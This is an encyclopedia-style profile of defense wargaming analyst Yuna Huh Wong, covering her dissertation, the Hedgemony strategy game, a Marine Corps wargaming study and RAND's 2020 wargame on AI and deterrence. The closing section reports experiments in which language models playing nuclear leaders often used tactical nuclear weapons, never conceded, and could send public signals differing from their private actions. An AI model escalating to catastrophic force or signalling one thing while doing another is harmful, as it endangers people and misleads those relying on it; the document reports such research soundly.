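# Yuna Huh Wong: career and work in defense wargaming

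## Education, career and present position

Yuna Huh Wong is an American policy analyst who designs, runs and studies wargames for the US defense establishment. In January 2026, the latest date for which her employment is known, she worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) in Laurel, Maryland. APL lists her as a wargaming expert in its National Security Analysis Department, where she leads a team of analysts. It lists the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research corporation in Virginia, as a former employer, so biographies that give IDA as her current employer are out of date. Her work includes a dissertation on civilians in military models, a strategy game she built with colleagues for the Pentagon, a wargame on artificial intelligence and deterrence, and a critique of how the Defense Department uses games.

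### Wargames and related terms

A wargame is a representation of conflict in which players make decisions and respond to the consequences. *Insights on Women Wargamers, Researchers and Leaders* (Snyder and Callahan, 2022) quotes Wong's short definition, "a way to model warfighting without the weapons." It traces the modern form to 1812, when a Prussian artillery officer invented a game called Kriegsspiel, German for "wargame". Players today generally work in teams, drawing up a plan for a given set of circumstances and carrying it out, often with boards, miniature forces and many-sided dice.

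Adjudication determines the results of the players' moves. It can rely on rules, dice, models or an umpire's judgment. Suppose the Blue player sends three unescorted supply ships through a strait to an island garrison, and the Red player has secretly placed a submarine in the strait. The rules give the submarine a one-in-three chance of sinking a ship, so the umpire rolls a six-sided die and counts a five or a six as a hit. A roll of five sinks one ship, and the garrison gets two-thirds of its supplies. Next turn, Blue must either pull warships off another task to guard the convoys or let the garrison run short. Red has learned that the route matters and may send a second submarine.

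Large official games can use computers for much of this work. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes Global 21, a Naval War College game with over 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. Modeling and simulation were central to its adjudication because the organizers wanted combat results accurate enough to apply to real situations.

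A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion of a scenario, often with no adjudication and no opponent who reacts. Officers might discuss how to supply the island and write down a plan, without an enemy submarine interfering. In *Is the Department of Defense Making Enough Progress in Wargaming?*, Wong and Heath (2021) count adjudicated games among the field's best practices. In their view, participants who only present a plan for a static scenario are planning, not wargaming against a thinking adversary.

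Wong came to wargaming from operations research, which uses quantitative and other formal methods to inform decisions, in her case military ones. An operations research analyst might calculate that ten unescorted convoys in the same strait would lose about 3.3 ships on average (10 × 1/3), and compare that loss with the cost of escorts. The calculation is useful as long as Red behaves as the analyst assumed.

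### From the Marine Corps to APL

According to her Johns Hopkins APL biography, Wong studied political science and economics as an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and earned a master's degree in political science at Columbia University. The years of these degrees are unknown. She earned her doctorate in policy analysis at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, part of the policy research organization RAND. Her dissertation appeared in March 2006.

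The dates of her Marine Corps job are unknown too. APL says she worked at the Marine Corps Combat Development Command, which plans how the service should organize and fight in future. According to RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with Wong, she studied political science and then worked for the Marines as an operations research analyst, but it is unclear whether she held the job before, during or after her doctorate.

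Wong had not expected to make gaming a focus of her career. At a conference she saw a group playing a wargame and felt at home among them. She describes them as BOGGSATs, for "a Bunch of Guys and Gals Sitting Around Tables". The conference was probably the 2011 wargaming one after which, according to Snyder and Callahan, she took up the hobby and soon began inviting gamers to her house to learn and practice. If so, she turned to gaming five years after her dissertation.

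She told RAND that the human drama of wargaming attracted her. A study or an expert's lecture seemed static and impersonal, whereas a game could get experts shouting at each other and reveal how differently they saw the same situation. She also cited a remark by Thomas Schelling, the Nobel laureate who had gamed at RAND, that people cannot list the things that have not occurred to them, however intelligent they are. A game can bring up one of those things because someone else chooses the next move. A single game can show that something is possible, but an analyst needs other methods to estimate how likely it is.

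In or shortly before May 2020, RAND named her codirector of its Center for Gaming. Her start date at RAND is unknown, but she was already there when she co-led the development of Hedgemony, a game in support of the 2018 National Defense Strategy. At RAND she also worked on a study of Marine Corps wargaming and the game on artificial intelligence.

She had moved to IDA by February 2021, when the biography printed with her article with Heath described her time at RAND in the past tense. Both organizations run federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which the US government finances and outside organizations operate. IDA manages three, and Wong worked in the Joint Advanced Warfighting Division of one of them, the Systems and Analyses Center. An announcement about the Women's Wargaming Network, a professional group she had founded, gives her title as research staff member (IDA,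 2021). By March 2022 she had run a few wargames at IDA to support research for its sponsors.

The latest dated source that places her at IDA is the caption to the Canadian War Museum's *Video File #4*, a page the museum created in June 2023. If the caption was current, she joined Johns Hopkins APL within the following two and a half years. APL is a university affiliated research center rather than an FFRDC, but it also does national security research for the government.

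Her team at APL develops analytical tools and techniques for problems that the laboratory describes as ranging from multipolar nuclear deterrence to digital wargaming. Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act by shaping its view of the losses and risks. When there are three nuclear powers rather than two, a deployment meant to deter one rival may alarm the other and lead it to respond in ways the first two had not planned for. Games suit such problems because the difficulty lies in how several parties react to one another.

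Digital wargaming can cover anything from a computerized map to software that adjudicates moves. Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* describes an APL product that joins large language models to an existing military simulation framework, so that a user can set up and query a simulation in ordinary language. Its adjudication is physics-based. In the strait example, software of that type might calculate from ranges and speeds whether the submarine could reach the convoy, which the umpire had only a die to decide. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) names Kevin Mather as the leader of the associated GenWar Lab. It is unknown whether Wong's team has any part in it.

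Alongside her APL post, Wong is an adjunct professor at Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, where she teaches courses on artificial intelligence and national security. She was teaching there by March 2022, but the year she began is unknown. Her class then included games about disinformation, facial recognition technology and autonomous weapons, which select and carry out some actions without a human decision each time.

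### *Ignoring the Innocent* (2006)

Wong's dissertation predates her interest in games, but it deals with whom to leave out, a problem that any designer of a model or game has to face. Wong (2006) argued that noncombatants had become important in US operations in cities. Recent experience showed that they could affect whether American forces met their tactical and strategic objectives across the whole spectrum of warfare. Yet the defense community, including its modelers, had done little systematic research on how civilians behave.

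The omission is easier to understand with a traditional combat model in view. A force-on-force model sets two armed sides against each other and tracks their losses. The simplest version, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, consists of two equations. If B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red shooters, then

dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB,

where r and b stand for how effective each side's shooters are. Each force shrinks at a rate proportional to the size of the other. Neither equation has a term for people who are not shooting, although in a city those people may block a road or make a soldier hold fire. The models in military use by 2006 were far more elaborate than this, but a similar complaint came from Tan (2004), in *Using agent-based modeling to assess the impact of martial law*, a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School: traditional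 attrition-based models often gave human behavior little weight.

Wong reviewed recent urban campaigns and identified civilian behavior that had affected US military activities. This approach is sensible for a planner, since everything on the resulting list has already mattered to troops at least once. But it leaves out behavior that did not affect American forces, however much it mattered to the civilians, and behavior that did not occur in any recent campaign.

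She recommended modeling the population in layers, starting with population density and other demographic characteristics, then adding simple behaviors, and finally complex ones. For an invented river town, a modeler could spread 20,000 people over the map in realistic proportions, then have them run from gunfire, then have families decide whether to leave by a bridge that the soldiers also need. A modeler who works in this order can stop early and still have something useful, since even a population that doesn't move shows how many people live beside a planned target. There is probably less evidence for the later layers, though, because a census can supply the density but nobody has measured the fears and loyalties that affect a family's decision to flee.

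She then assessed methods for modeling large numbers of noncombatants and proposed agent-based modeling, in which each simulated person, or agent, has a position and a few rules. At every step the program checks each agent's surroundings and applies the rules, and the crowd's behavior results from thousands of these steps. In the river town, for example, every agent might have the rule "if there is shooting within 200 meters, head for the nearest exit from the district". When a firefight starts in the market, the fleeing agents jam the bridge and delay a Blue convoy, although the program has no rule about traffic jams. Lanchester's equations could not produce this delay because they include neither the bridge nor individual people.

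Tan had already used the technique to study martial law in a representative Iraqi town. Wong argued that modelers could extend the military's existing force-on-force models to urban operations by adding agent-based civilians. This would spare the military from waiting, possibly for years, while others built, tested and accredited (officially approved for a particular use) new urban combat models. For an organization already conducting urban operations, this was a strong reason to accept an imperfect tool.

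Civilians added to an older model can affect the results only in ways that model can represent. If its simulated soldiers have no rule for holding fire when a crowd is in the way, the model will count civilian deaths but the soldiers will behave as before, which misses much of what Wong wanted to capture. Checking the rules for civilian behavior is even harder, because a simulated crowd can look convincing but flee for the wrong reasons, and the shortage of research that Wong described also meant a shortage of data to test it against. She stated her aim cautiously, as background research to help others include noncombatants more formally in models, simulations and training scenarios.

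Progress after that was slow, at least in training. Twelve years later, in a dissertation at Old Dominion University, Beam (2018) found no viable autonomous simulation of civilians for teaching troops how to deal with them. The only workable method was to employ many role-players, either in live exercises or controlling simulated people in a wargame, and military leaders were choosing to forgo the training. Beam's remedy, which was close to Wong's, was a multi-agent model built on cognitive principles and meant to be cheap enough for routine use. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Multi-Dimensional Modeling for Irregular Warfare*, written after the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, acknowledges that the human side of conflict is challenging to model but still objects to ignoring it or treating it as part of the physical side.

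## Two RAND projects: Hedgemony and the Marine Corps wargaming study

At RAND, Wong co-led the development of Hedgemony, a tabletop game about allocating limited military resources against several rivals. The first version supported the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which set out the Defense Department's priorities. Wong and her colleagues left out most of the detail of combat so that players would concentrate on which forces to pay for and where to keep them.

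The game has six credited designers: Michael Linick, John Yurchak, Michael Spirtas, Stephen Dalzell, Wong and Yvonne Crane. *Want to Learn How the Pentagon Works?* (Peck, 2020) quotes Spirtas as saying that RAND had been making games since the 1950s. RAND had never sold one to the public until it released Hedgemony in September 2020 for $250 (The Washington Times, 2020). That spring, Wong had told RAND that the boxed version could help graduate students, service members, and the staff and students of war colleges, which teach strategy to senior officers. According to *A Think Tank Just Created a Board Game*, RAND did not foresee how popular the game would be.

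### How the game works

The game has six roles. Blue is the United States and its partners in NATO and the European Union, and Red is Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. Each player has its own objectives, military forces, and a pool of resources that refills periodically. Players first outline a strategy, then spend resources and move forces to carry it out while the others do the same.

The US player's difficulty is mostly in choosing among four uses for the same money. Force structure is the number and kinds of units. Modernization replaces old weapons with better ones, though the benefit usually comes years later. Readiness is how well prepared existing units are to fight now. Posture is where those units are stationed, which affects how quickly they can reach a crisis.

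An example with invented numbers, simpler than the game's own, shows how these choices conflict. Suppose the US player receives 10 resource points a turn. Deterring China takes 6 points' worth of missile units in the Pacific, and deterring Russia takes 4 points to keep a brigade in Poland, so funding both uses up the budget. Next turn both commitments need funding again, but the China player has enlarged its missile force, and the Pacific now takes 8 points. The US player can fund the Pacific fully and leave the brigade in Poland with 2 of the 4 points it needs, or fund Poland fully and fall 2 points short in the Pacific. Cutting training would free 2 points and keep both forces in place, but the troops would be less prepared if a war started that year.

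A spreadsheet could have produced the first division of the money, 6 and 4, but the second depended on China's response. Wong described the problem to RAND in similar terms, as how to balance resources against living adversaries who are developing their own strategies.

The US player in Hedgemony commands only the Defense Department, and so cannot impose sanctions or offer foreign aid. The game also simplifies the laws and procedures that govern a real defense budget. In professional wargames, a neutral group called the white cell often adjudicates, according to Defense News' *Marine wargames offer a look at the future and fuel dissent* (2024). Hedgemony likewise depends on facilitators, who need to know a good deal about how the Pentagon builds and manages its forces.

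### The name, and the missing battles

The extra "d" in the game's title is a deliberate pun on "hedge" and "hegemony." In RAND's video about the game, also titled *Hedgemony*, Linick explains that players had noticed that the United States was a status quo power, mostly trying to keep the world as it was, and that it faced a great deal of uncertainty about who would challenge it and where. He says the best response to that much uncertainty is to hedge. Wong adds that in political science a hegemon is the strongest country, which tends to enforce an order on the rest.

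Scholars of international relations also use "hedging" in a narrower sense, to mean pursuing opposite policies toward the same state, such as trading with China while arming against it. The game's sense is closer to the financial one. In the example above, the US player who splits 10 points between the Pacific and Poland accepts a weaker position in each place to avoid being helpless in either.

The game leaves out operational detail in response to a complaint from its users. Chris Dougherty, who helped write the strategy, says in the video that the games he had seen in earlier strategy efforts were often "operational games masquerading as strategic games", in which players moved tanks, planes and ships around a map and never got to questions of defense strategy. Jim Mitre, who directed the work on the strategy, thinks such games are great for finding out how one military would do against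 another but don't help set priorities across regions, missions and years.

Whether 6 points of missiles are enough to deter China depends on how a battle would go, so a game that leaves out the battle has to rely on an assumption. If that assumption is too generous, players will learn to make a trade that would fail in a war. The designers' choice therefore makes most sense when analysts have already studied the fighting with other games and models, and Hedgemony takes rough versions of their results as given.

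### What the strategy's authors got from it

Dougherty says in the same video that the game put the big strategic choices first, and that the feelings and reactions it produced helped his team develop the strategy. Wong remembers the players taking the situation seriously at once, particularly when China or Russia was involved. The video is good evidence that officials found the game useful, though RAND was presenting its own product. Neither Dougherty nor Mitre names a decision in the video that the game changed.

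The game Hedgemony probably did not supply the strategy's force numbers. Cole (2021), in *Hedgemony*, cites budget analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, on the forces the strategy required: 58 Army brigade combat teams, 355 Navy ships, about 1,200 Air Force aircraft and 185,000 Marines. The administration did not explain how it derived these figures from its fairly general goals, an omission the analysts considered normal. A game like Hedgemony is better suited to an earlier stage, when officials need to find out which of their goals compete for the same forces.

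Officials outside the United States also saw a use for Hedgemony. Darren Huxley, the Australian Defence Department's director of strategic wargaming, told Defence Connect that his colleagues usually start conversations about strategy with seminar games, discussions built around a scenario. The choices open to players in those games vary widely with their backgrounds. A former submariner and a former budget officer may propose options that nobody can compare. Hedgemony gives both the same options and prices, so an organizer can run it twice and compare the players' choices. But players can't easily pick an option the designers didn't think of.

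### The Marine Corps War College trial

Colonel Brian Cole, who directed a course at the Marine Corps War College, gives the fullest account of Hedgemony in a classroom. Students played it for two days in the spring semester of the 2021 academic year, in two games of about 15 players each. They spent the first day learning the rules and fixing anything that got in the way of play. Wong and Sebastian Bae, who had both been at RAND when the game was designed, facilitated.

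The college added considerable expertise to the boxed game. Course directors played the US president, checking that Blue's strategies were sound without dictating them. Specialists on Russia, China and the Middle East advised the Red players, who made the final decisions themselves. Cole considered these advisers essential, arguing that the exercise would have lost all its learning objectives if students had simply been as wily as they liked.

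He has a point about teaching, since a student who beats an implausible Iran learns little about Iran. But the same advice could harm research, because an expert who steers Red toward characteristic behavior will also steer it away from some of the surprises that Wong values in games.

In one round, North Korea unexpectedly met its objectives and won, because its players had chosen limited, realistic aims that neither Blue nor the other Red countries paid much attention to. Cole blames the Blue players for not understanding what North Korea wanted and for communicating poorly about it. The class discussed the mistakes and went on playing. Modest aims are easier to achieve, so the United States did not necessarily lose much, but the win shows that players can run out of attention as well as money. A student on the US side complained that "everyone was out to get us, all the time", so a quiet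 North Korea may have been a relief.

Cole concludes from his and his colleagues' observations that the game gave students deeper insight into strategy and defense resources. He reports no test of what the students knew before and after, and no comparison with a class that spent the two days on something else. The conditions were also unusually good, with a designer in the room and a specialist for most of the adversaries. A college that bought the game and assigned an ordinary instructor to run it might get worse results.

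Cole reports two problems. The first is that the designers built the game around the world of 2017, so by 2021 some scenarios and victory conditions no longer mattered and others were missing. Officials writing a strategy in 2017 needed that detail to find the game convincing, but later teachers have to update it. Instructors can write new scenarios and victory conditions, though Cole warns them not to underestimate the work. The second problem is that facilitators need experience in developing and managing forces. Cole also recommends playing near the end of the academic year, once students have covered enough of the curriculum to play in a meaningful way.

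A game master made a different complaint in 2026, that the adversary players sat idle. The design makes this likely. Wong described Hedgemony to RAND as a game in which you play the Defense Department and other players can be its rivals, and Peck likewise puts Blue at the center, with Red there to challenge it. This is reasonable if the aim is to help Pentagon officials think, because Red's players are there to assist. But in a class or a hobby group, the person playing Iran also expects an active part. North Korea's win at the War College suggests that a Red team with its own strategy and a good adviser can stay busy, but this requires more staff than many groups have.

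### The study of Marine Corps wargaming

Besides Hedgemony, a single game for one set of decisions, Wong's other large project of this period dealt with how an organization should equip itself to run many wargames. She wrote *Next-Generation Wargaming for the U.S. Marine Corps* (2019) with Bae, Elizabeth Bartels and Benjamin Smith. Bill Inserra, a study lead in the Marine Corps' Operations Analysis Division, had commissioned the study in 2017, according to the Marine Corps Association.

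The Marine Corps was about to invest in wargaming and wanted to know what to buy. The team looked at other wargaming centers for features, practices and tools that the Marines might use or adapt. It collected information about the centers' processes, facilities and staff skills through research and interviews.

Wong and colleagues then divided wargames into types and listed the tasks each involves, to show where in the process a tool might help. One type supports the development of new concepts. Suppose the Marines have an idea for supplying small units on islands. A map, some counters and an experienced umpire may be enough to find out whether it makes sense. If they later want to choose between two missiles for those units, the umpire will need figures for range and accuracy, and perhaps a computer model to calculate hits. An expensive simulation bought for the second game could slow the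 first, because someone would have to program each new idea before anyone could try it.

Simulation enthusiasts in the service accepted a version of this reasoning. The Marine Corps Association article that mentions Inserra discusses how "live, virtual and constructive" simulations can add to a wargame. Live simulations use real troops and real equipment, virtual ones have real people operate simulators, and constructive ones simulate the people as well. The article says the simulations' value depends on the type of game, and it draws on the RAND team's list of types.

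The recommendations came as three courses of action, for low, medium and high levels of resources. This format was practical because the Marine Corps would still have a plan if it received less money than expected. The evidence behind the recommendations is limited, because people who work at a wargaming center can say which tools they use and which they don't, but their answers don't establish that the tools led to better decisions.

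### The Quantico wargaming center

General Robert Neller, then commandant of the Marine Corps, announced plans for a new wargaming center in 2017, the year the RAND study began. Much of the planning came after the study appeared. By February 2020, when the Marine Corps Association's *An Invigorated Approach to Wargaming* described the project, the center was also meant to serve the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers. The article quotes guidance from Neller's successor that wargaming, modeling and simulation should inform the planning behind the service's budget. In the same guidance, he admitted that the Marine Corps had a poor record of turning concepts into action, partly for lack of analysis and experiments. The RAND team was therefore advising on a capability whose size and customers were still changing, and its study does not show how the finished center works.

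The center is at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia and is now called the General Robert B. Neller Center for Wargaming and Analysis. Marine Corps Times reported from its dedication that officials had promised in 2017 to at least double the service's wargaming capacity, to 20 games a year, including two large ones with 250 participants each. Shephard Media's *New rules* gives the same total but says every game could have up to 250 people. That would mean as many as 5,000 places a year, compared with 500 in the two large games of the original plan. *New rules* also describes a building and software meant for coalition games at the highest levels of classification.

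The Marine Corps' Wargaming Division already runs an annual game, Expeditionary Warrior, with the other services and foreign partners to examine the future of the force. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory's *Wargaming Division* presents such games as part of a broader body of evidence and calls for a next-generation approach that integrates advanced modeling and simulation.

More wargames will not necessarily settle disputes over their results. The Marine Corps has said that wargame results helped support its recent decisions on how to prepare for the next war, but Defense News found critics who remained unconvinced. Better models could answer some of their objections, but most critics will never be able to examine a highly classified game. The center was due to begin initial operations in fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026, but it is unknown whether it did.

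## The 2020 wargame on artificial intelligence and deterrence

In another RAND project, Wong and eight colleagues studied what might happen once machines make some military decisions faster than people can follow. RAND published the results in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, with Wong as first author. Her coauthors included John Yurchak, one of Hedgemony's designers, and Sebastian Bae, who had worked on the Marine Corps study. In her May 2020 interview with RAND, she asked, "If you make decisions at machine speeds, can things escalate at machine speeds?" The team described the work as exploratory and limited it to conventional (nonnuclear) crises and conflicts.

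### Deterrence and escalation

So far, people have only had to deter other people. Junichi Fukuda, who summarized the study for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in December 2020, lists three conditions for successful deterrence: the adversary must be rational, and the deterring state must have both the means to carry out its threat and a credible way to signal its intentions. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, takes a further condition from Schelling, that the adversary must believe it will escape punishment if it complies.

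In a hypothetical case, Blue warns that it will sink any submarine that enters a strait. Red's captain will stay out if he thinks Blue can find him, would fire, and will leave him alone elsewhere. Autonomous patrol aircraft that attack within seconds could make the threat more convincing. They could also give a captain who has already entered less reason to turn back, because he may doubt that anyone would call them off if he did. Lonergan expects speed to have both effects, and doubts that military AI will affect deterrence in any uniform way.

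Extended deterrence means deterring attacks on an ally as well as on oneself. It is harder to make credible because the protector has to seem willing to lose its own people over someone else's territory. Stationing troops or manned ships near the ally helps, since an attacker would probably have to kill some of the protector's troops or sailors. Ships without crews might not have that effect, which is one reason the study matters to Japan and South Korea.

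Inadvertent escalation occurs when deliberate actions increase the intensity or scope of a conflict in a way that nobody intended. It differs from an accident, such as a missile that launches because of a fault. Burgess Laird, another of Wong's coauthors, gives an example in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary on confrontations between the United States and Russia. Around 2030, NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defenses and command posts in Kaliningrad, as part of a campaign to expel an invasion force from the Baltics. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks. Moscow may therefore conclude that NATO is trying to disarm it, and may use nuclear weapons while it still can, even though NATO did not intend the strikes to have that result.

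### How the game unfolded

Wong and her colleagues set their game in a future East Asia where China was dominant and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. Every side had AI and autonomous systems. The study's findings come from a single wargame, and neither RAND's summary nor Fukuda's gives the number of players.

In Fukuda's account, China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's centralized AI system for supporting decisions. The attack achieved little because China's carriers were not very modern. Japan and the United States then held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set the missile defenses on their warships to full autonomy, and China only watched.

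China's AI next directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The move baffled the Americans, and the blockade failed. China then escalated to unrestricted submarine operations and used AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port. An unmanned Japanese cargo ship sank during this campaign.

Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The allies then decided that China's behavior was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first human deaths of the game. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and US fleets near the Senkakus. Despite their missile defenses, the fleets suffered damage and casualties. They withdrew beyond the range of China's missiles, and China declared victory. The US side said that if play had continued, it would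 have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

Wong told RAND that the team had speculated about a war in which robots destroyed only one another and nobody cared or even noticed. She said it was "a different game" after the first deaths, which ended that possibility.

### Who decides and who is exposed

The study compares forces by whether people or machines make most of the decisions and which of them are mainly present on the battlefield. Fukuda reports that when people decide and machines fight, escalation is less likely and miscalculation has less serious consequences. People can stop to reconsider, and the loss of a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. When machines decide and people are on the battlefield, escalation becomes extremely likely and mistakes have more serious consequences.

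Some invented numbers show how the two factors combine. Suppose a side makes a misjudged attack in 10% of weeks if people decide and in 30% if machines do. Suppose also that the victim retaliates heavily 80% of the time if the attack kills people, but only 20% of the time if it destroys a machine. Multiplying the two figures gives the weekly chance of heavy retaliation:

| | People exposed | Machines exposed |
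|---|---|---|
| **People decide** | 8% | 2% |
| **Machines decide** | 24% | 6% |

The top right and bottom left cells match the ranking Fukuda reports. The order of the other two depends entirely on the numbers chosen, so a planner comparing an all-human force with an all-machine one needs real estimates of both factors.

The multiplication is also valid only if attackers are no more willing to shoot at a machine than at a person. If they attacked unmanned targets four times as often, the 10% would become 40%, and the safest cell would rise from 2% to 8%, the same as for an all-human force. China's campaign against unmanned ships and aircraft suggests this is a real possibility.

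In the game, China mostly let machines make decisions and put people at risk. Japan and the United States mostly let people make decisions and put machines at risk, though their fleets also had crews and took casualties. Fukuda concludes that the allies' approach was less escalatory but let China choose when the conflict intensified. A commander who keeps people in charge of every decision may therefore lose the initiative, and will be under pressure to hand more decisions to machines as a war goes badly.

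### Signals, allies and recommendations

The players put their systems on different autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. The clearest case is the missile defenses at the Senkaku exercises, where a commander who lets the ship fire by itself gives up some ability to hold back, which should make an attacker more cautious. But an adversary can't see a software setting from outside, so the signal works only if China hears about it and believes it. China's inaction also doesn't show whether the signal worked, because China may not have intended to attack the exercises anyway.

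RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals involved in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation. Laird's commentary describes a possible case in which a state reduces its attacks to make room for diplomacy, and the other side's autonomous weapons, programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity, respond to the lull by advancing. People also misread such pauses, but a diplomat can call the other side to ask what it intends.

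Deterrence also involves more relationships that can be misjudged, because people will have to deter machines, and machines will have to deter people and other machines. Officers may not understand the decisions of their own side's systems, let alone an adversary's.

The study found that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones, but that replacing manned systems with unmanned ones may not look to allies like a weaker security commitment. Both findings could be true if allies and adversaries judge the systems differently. Tokyo might be satisfied with a larger number of unmanned American ships, while Beijing notices that it could sink several of them without killing an American. If so, asking allies whether they feel reassured would be a poor way to find out whether the adversary is deterred.

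RAND's summary recommends that researchers extend deterrence theory to cover AI and autonomous systems, and run more wargames, on other scenarios and at both the operational and strategic levels. It also recommends that planners evaluate the potential for escalation in new systems and in new operating concepts, the plans for using them. The study also suggests learning from past cases in which autonomous systems inadvertently attacked friendly forces or civilians.

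Wong told RAND that the United States and China both seemed committed to investing in these technologies, and that people needed to ask whether some systems were inherently more escalatory before fielding them, not in the middle of a crisis. This advice does not depend on the game's predictions being correct, because testing a system for escalation before buying it is cheap compared with withdrawing it from a fleet.

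### Was speed the cause?

RAND states that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame." Wong gave a broader description in the interview, saying that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. Fukuda's account supports her version better because it does not tie any particular move to speed.

The blockade is the best example of people misreading an AI's choice. China's AI chose a small, limited action, and the Americans could not work out its purpose. Speed had little to do with their confusion. A destroyer takes hours or days to reach a port, so they had time to think about the move, and more time would not have helped them understand it.

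The sinking of the cargo ship and the loss of the patrol aircraft could also be explained by China treating unmanned losses as minor. Fukuda suggests that its submarine operations may have seemed low-risk because nobody was aboard the targets. The allies did not regard the losses as minor. They then deliberately sank the manned submarine, and the missile attack was retaliation for that sinking. Fleets without any AI could have exchanged similar attacks.

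Speed may have mattered within some of these moves. For example, if autonomous systems shot down the patrol aircraft before a Chinese officer could intervene, the allies responded to something no person had chosen. Fukuda does not report whether that happened. Designers could test the effect of speed by running the same scenario twice, once with a rule that every AI decision waits an hour for human approval, and seeing whether the submarine still sinks.

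The study separates software that gives advice or runs a cyber defense ("autonomous at rest") from machines that move, such as drones. It also separates systems that decide at machine speed from those slow enough to work with people, but how speed affects risk remains uncertain. Fukuda considers faster systems generally riskier, with exceptions. In the game, the allies' fast missile defenses provoked no reaction at the Senkaku exercises, while an order to one slow ship caused confusion.

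A more basic problem is that Laoshi was imaginary, so people had to make its choices, directly or through rules they had written. The game therefore shows that officials can be baffled by an order they believe came from a machine and may respond badly, but it can't show that a real system would send one destroyer to one port.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that when people play a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why they make their decisions. The RAND game did well by that standard because it showed that the loss of an unmanned system can seem minor to the attacker but intolerable to the victim, a difference planners might not have thought to ask about. But different players might have ignored the blockade or stopped after the cargo ship.

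### Experiments on drones and AI

Two incidents on Turkey's border in 2015 suggest that states respond more strongly to losing a manned aircraft than a drone. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a manned Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this difference by running seven short games with 28 national security practitioners. Each team planned a US response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a similar plane and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

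All three teams that lost a manned plane recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would have given all three the manned plane only one time in 35. That is suggestive for such a small experiment, and in a survey, 158 US military officers also favored stronger retaliation for a manned aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

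These results support Wong's observation about the first deaths but fit the earlier part of her game less well, since Japan and the United States sank a manned submarine after losing only machines. Lin-Greenberg allows that repeated attacks on drones could provoke a stronger response, particularly if they start to affect a state's ability to operate. He also reports another wargame in which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones in the first place. His main games had no opposing team, so they measured one response to one loss, whereas the RAND players faced a campaign.

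In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies tested a different part of the problem in two exercises, described in *Algorithmic Stability*. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, managed a crisis with a nuclear rival. Some received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, and others knew only that these were uncertain. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how the groups first responded, and most players in both groups combined diplomacy with other measures. The researchers criticized earlier warnings about AI for relying on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames, the kinds of evidence the RAND study used.

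The exercises varied what players knew about the rival's AI, but not how fast the AI acted or whether it made decisions. The rival's moves followed a script. With 29 players, the researchers could also have missed a moderate effect. Their results are evidence against the idea that the mere presence of military AI makes officials reckless, but they do not answer Wong's question about machine speed.

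More recent experiments use language models instead of human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models could also choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose any of them.

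Payne's results on deadlines are particularly relevant to Wong's question. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Time pressure may matter even when the players are machines, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. He also built in accidents that occasionally made a player's action more severe than it had chosen. The opponent saw the action but couldn't tell that it was a mistake. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme.

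League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, are more skeptical. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they put two AI players in a border crisis and expected to see similar escalation. In the first two versions of the game, the players set their own goals and avoided war, even after one of them, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

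The two analysts suggest that the goals written into a game, rather than a model's disposition, may cause the escalation. They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move, while Payne's players chose from a menu, so the format could explain part of the difference. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying only the goals and the format. The same concern about goals applies to the RAND game, in which China began by announcing that it would impose its will on the region. A China with more modest aims might not have used a blockade, whatever its AI advised.

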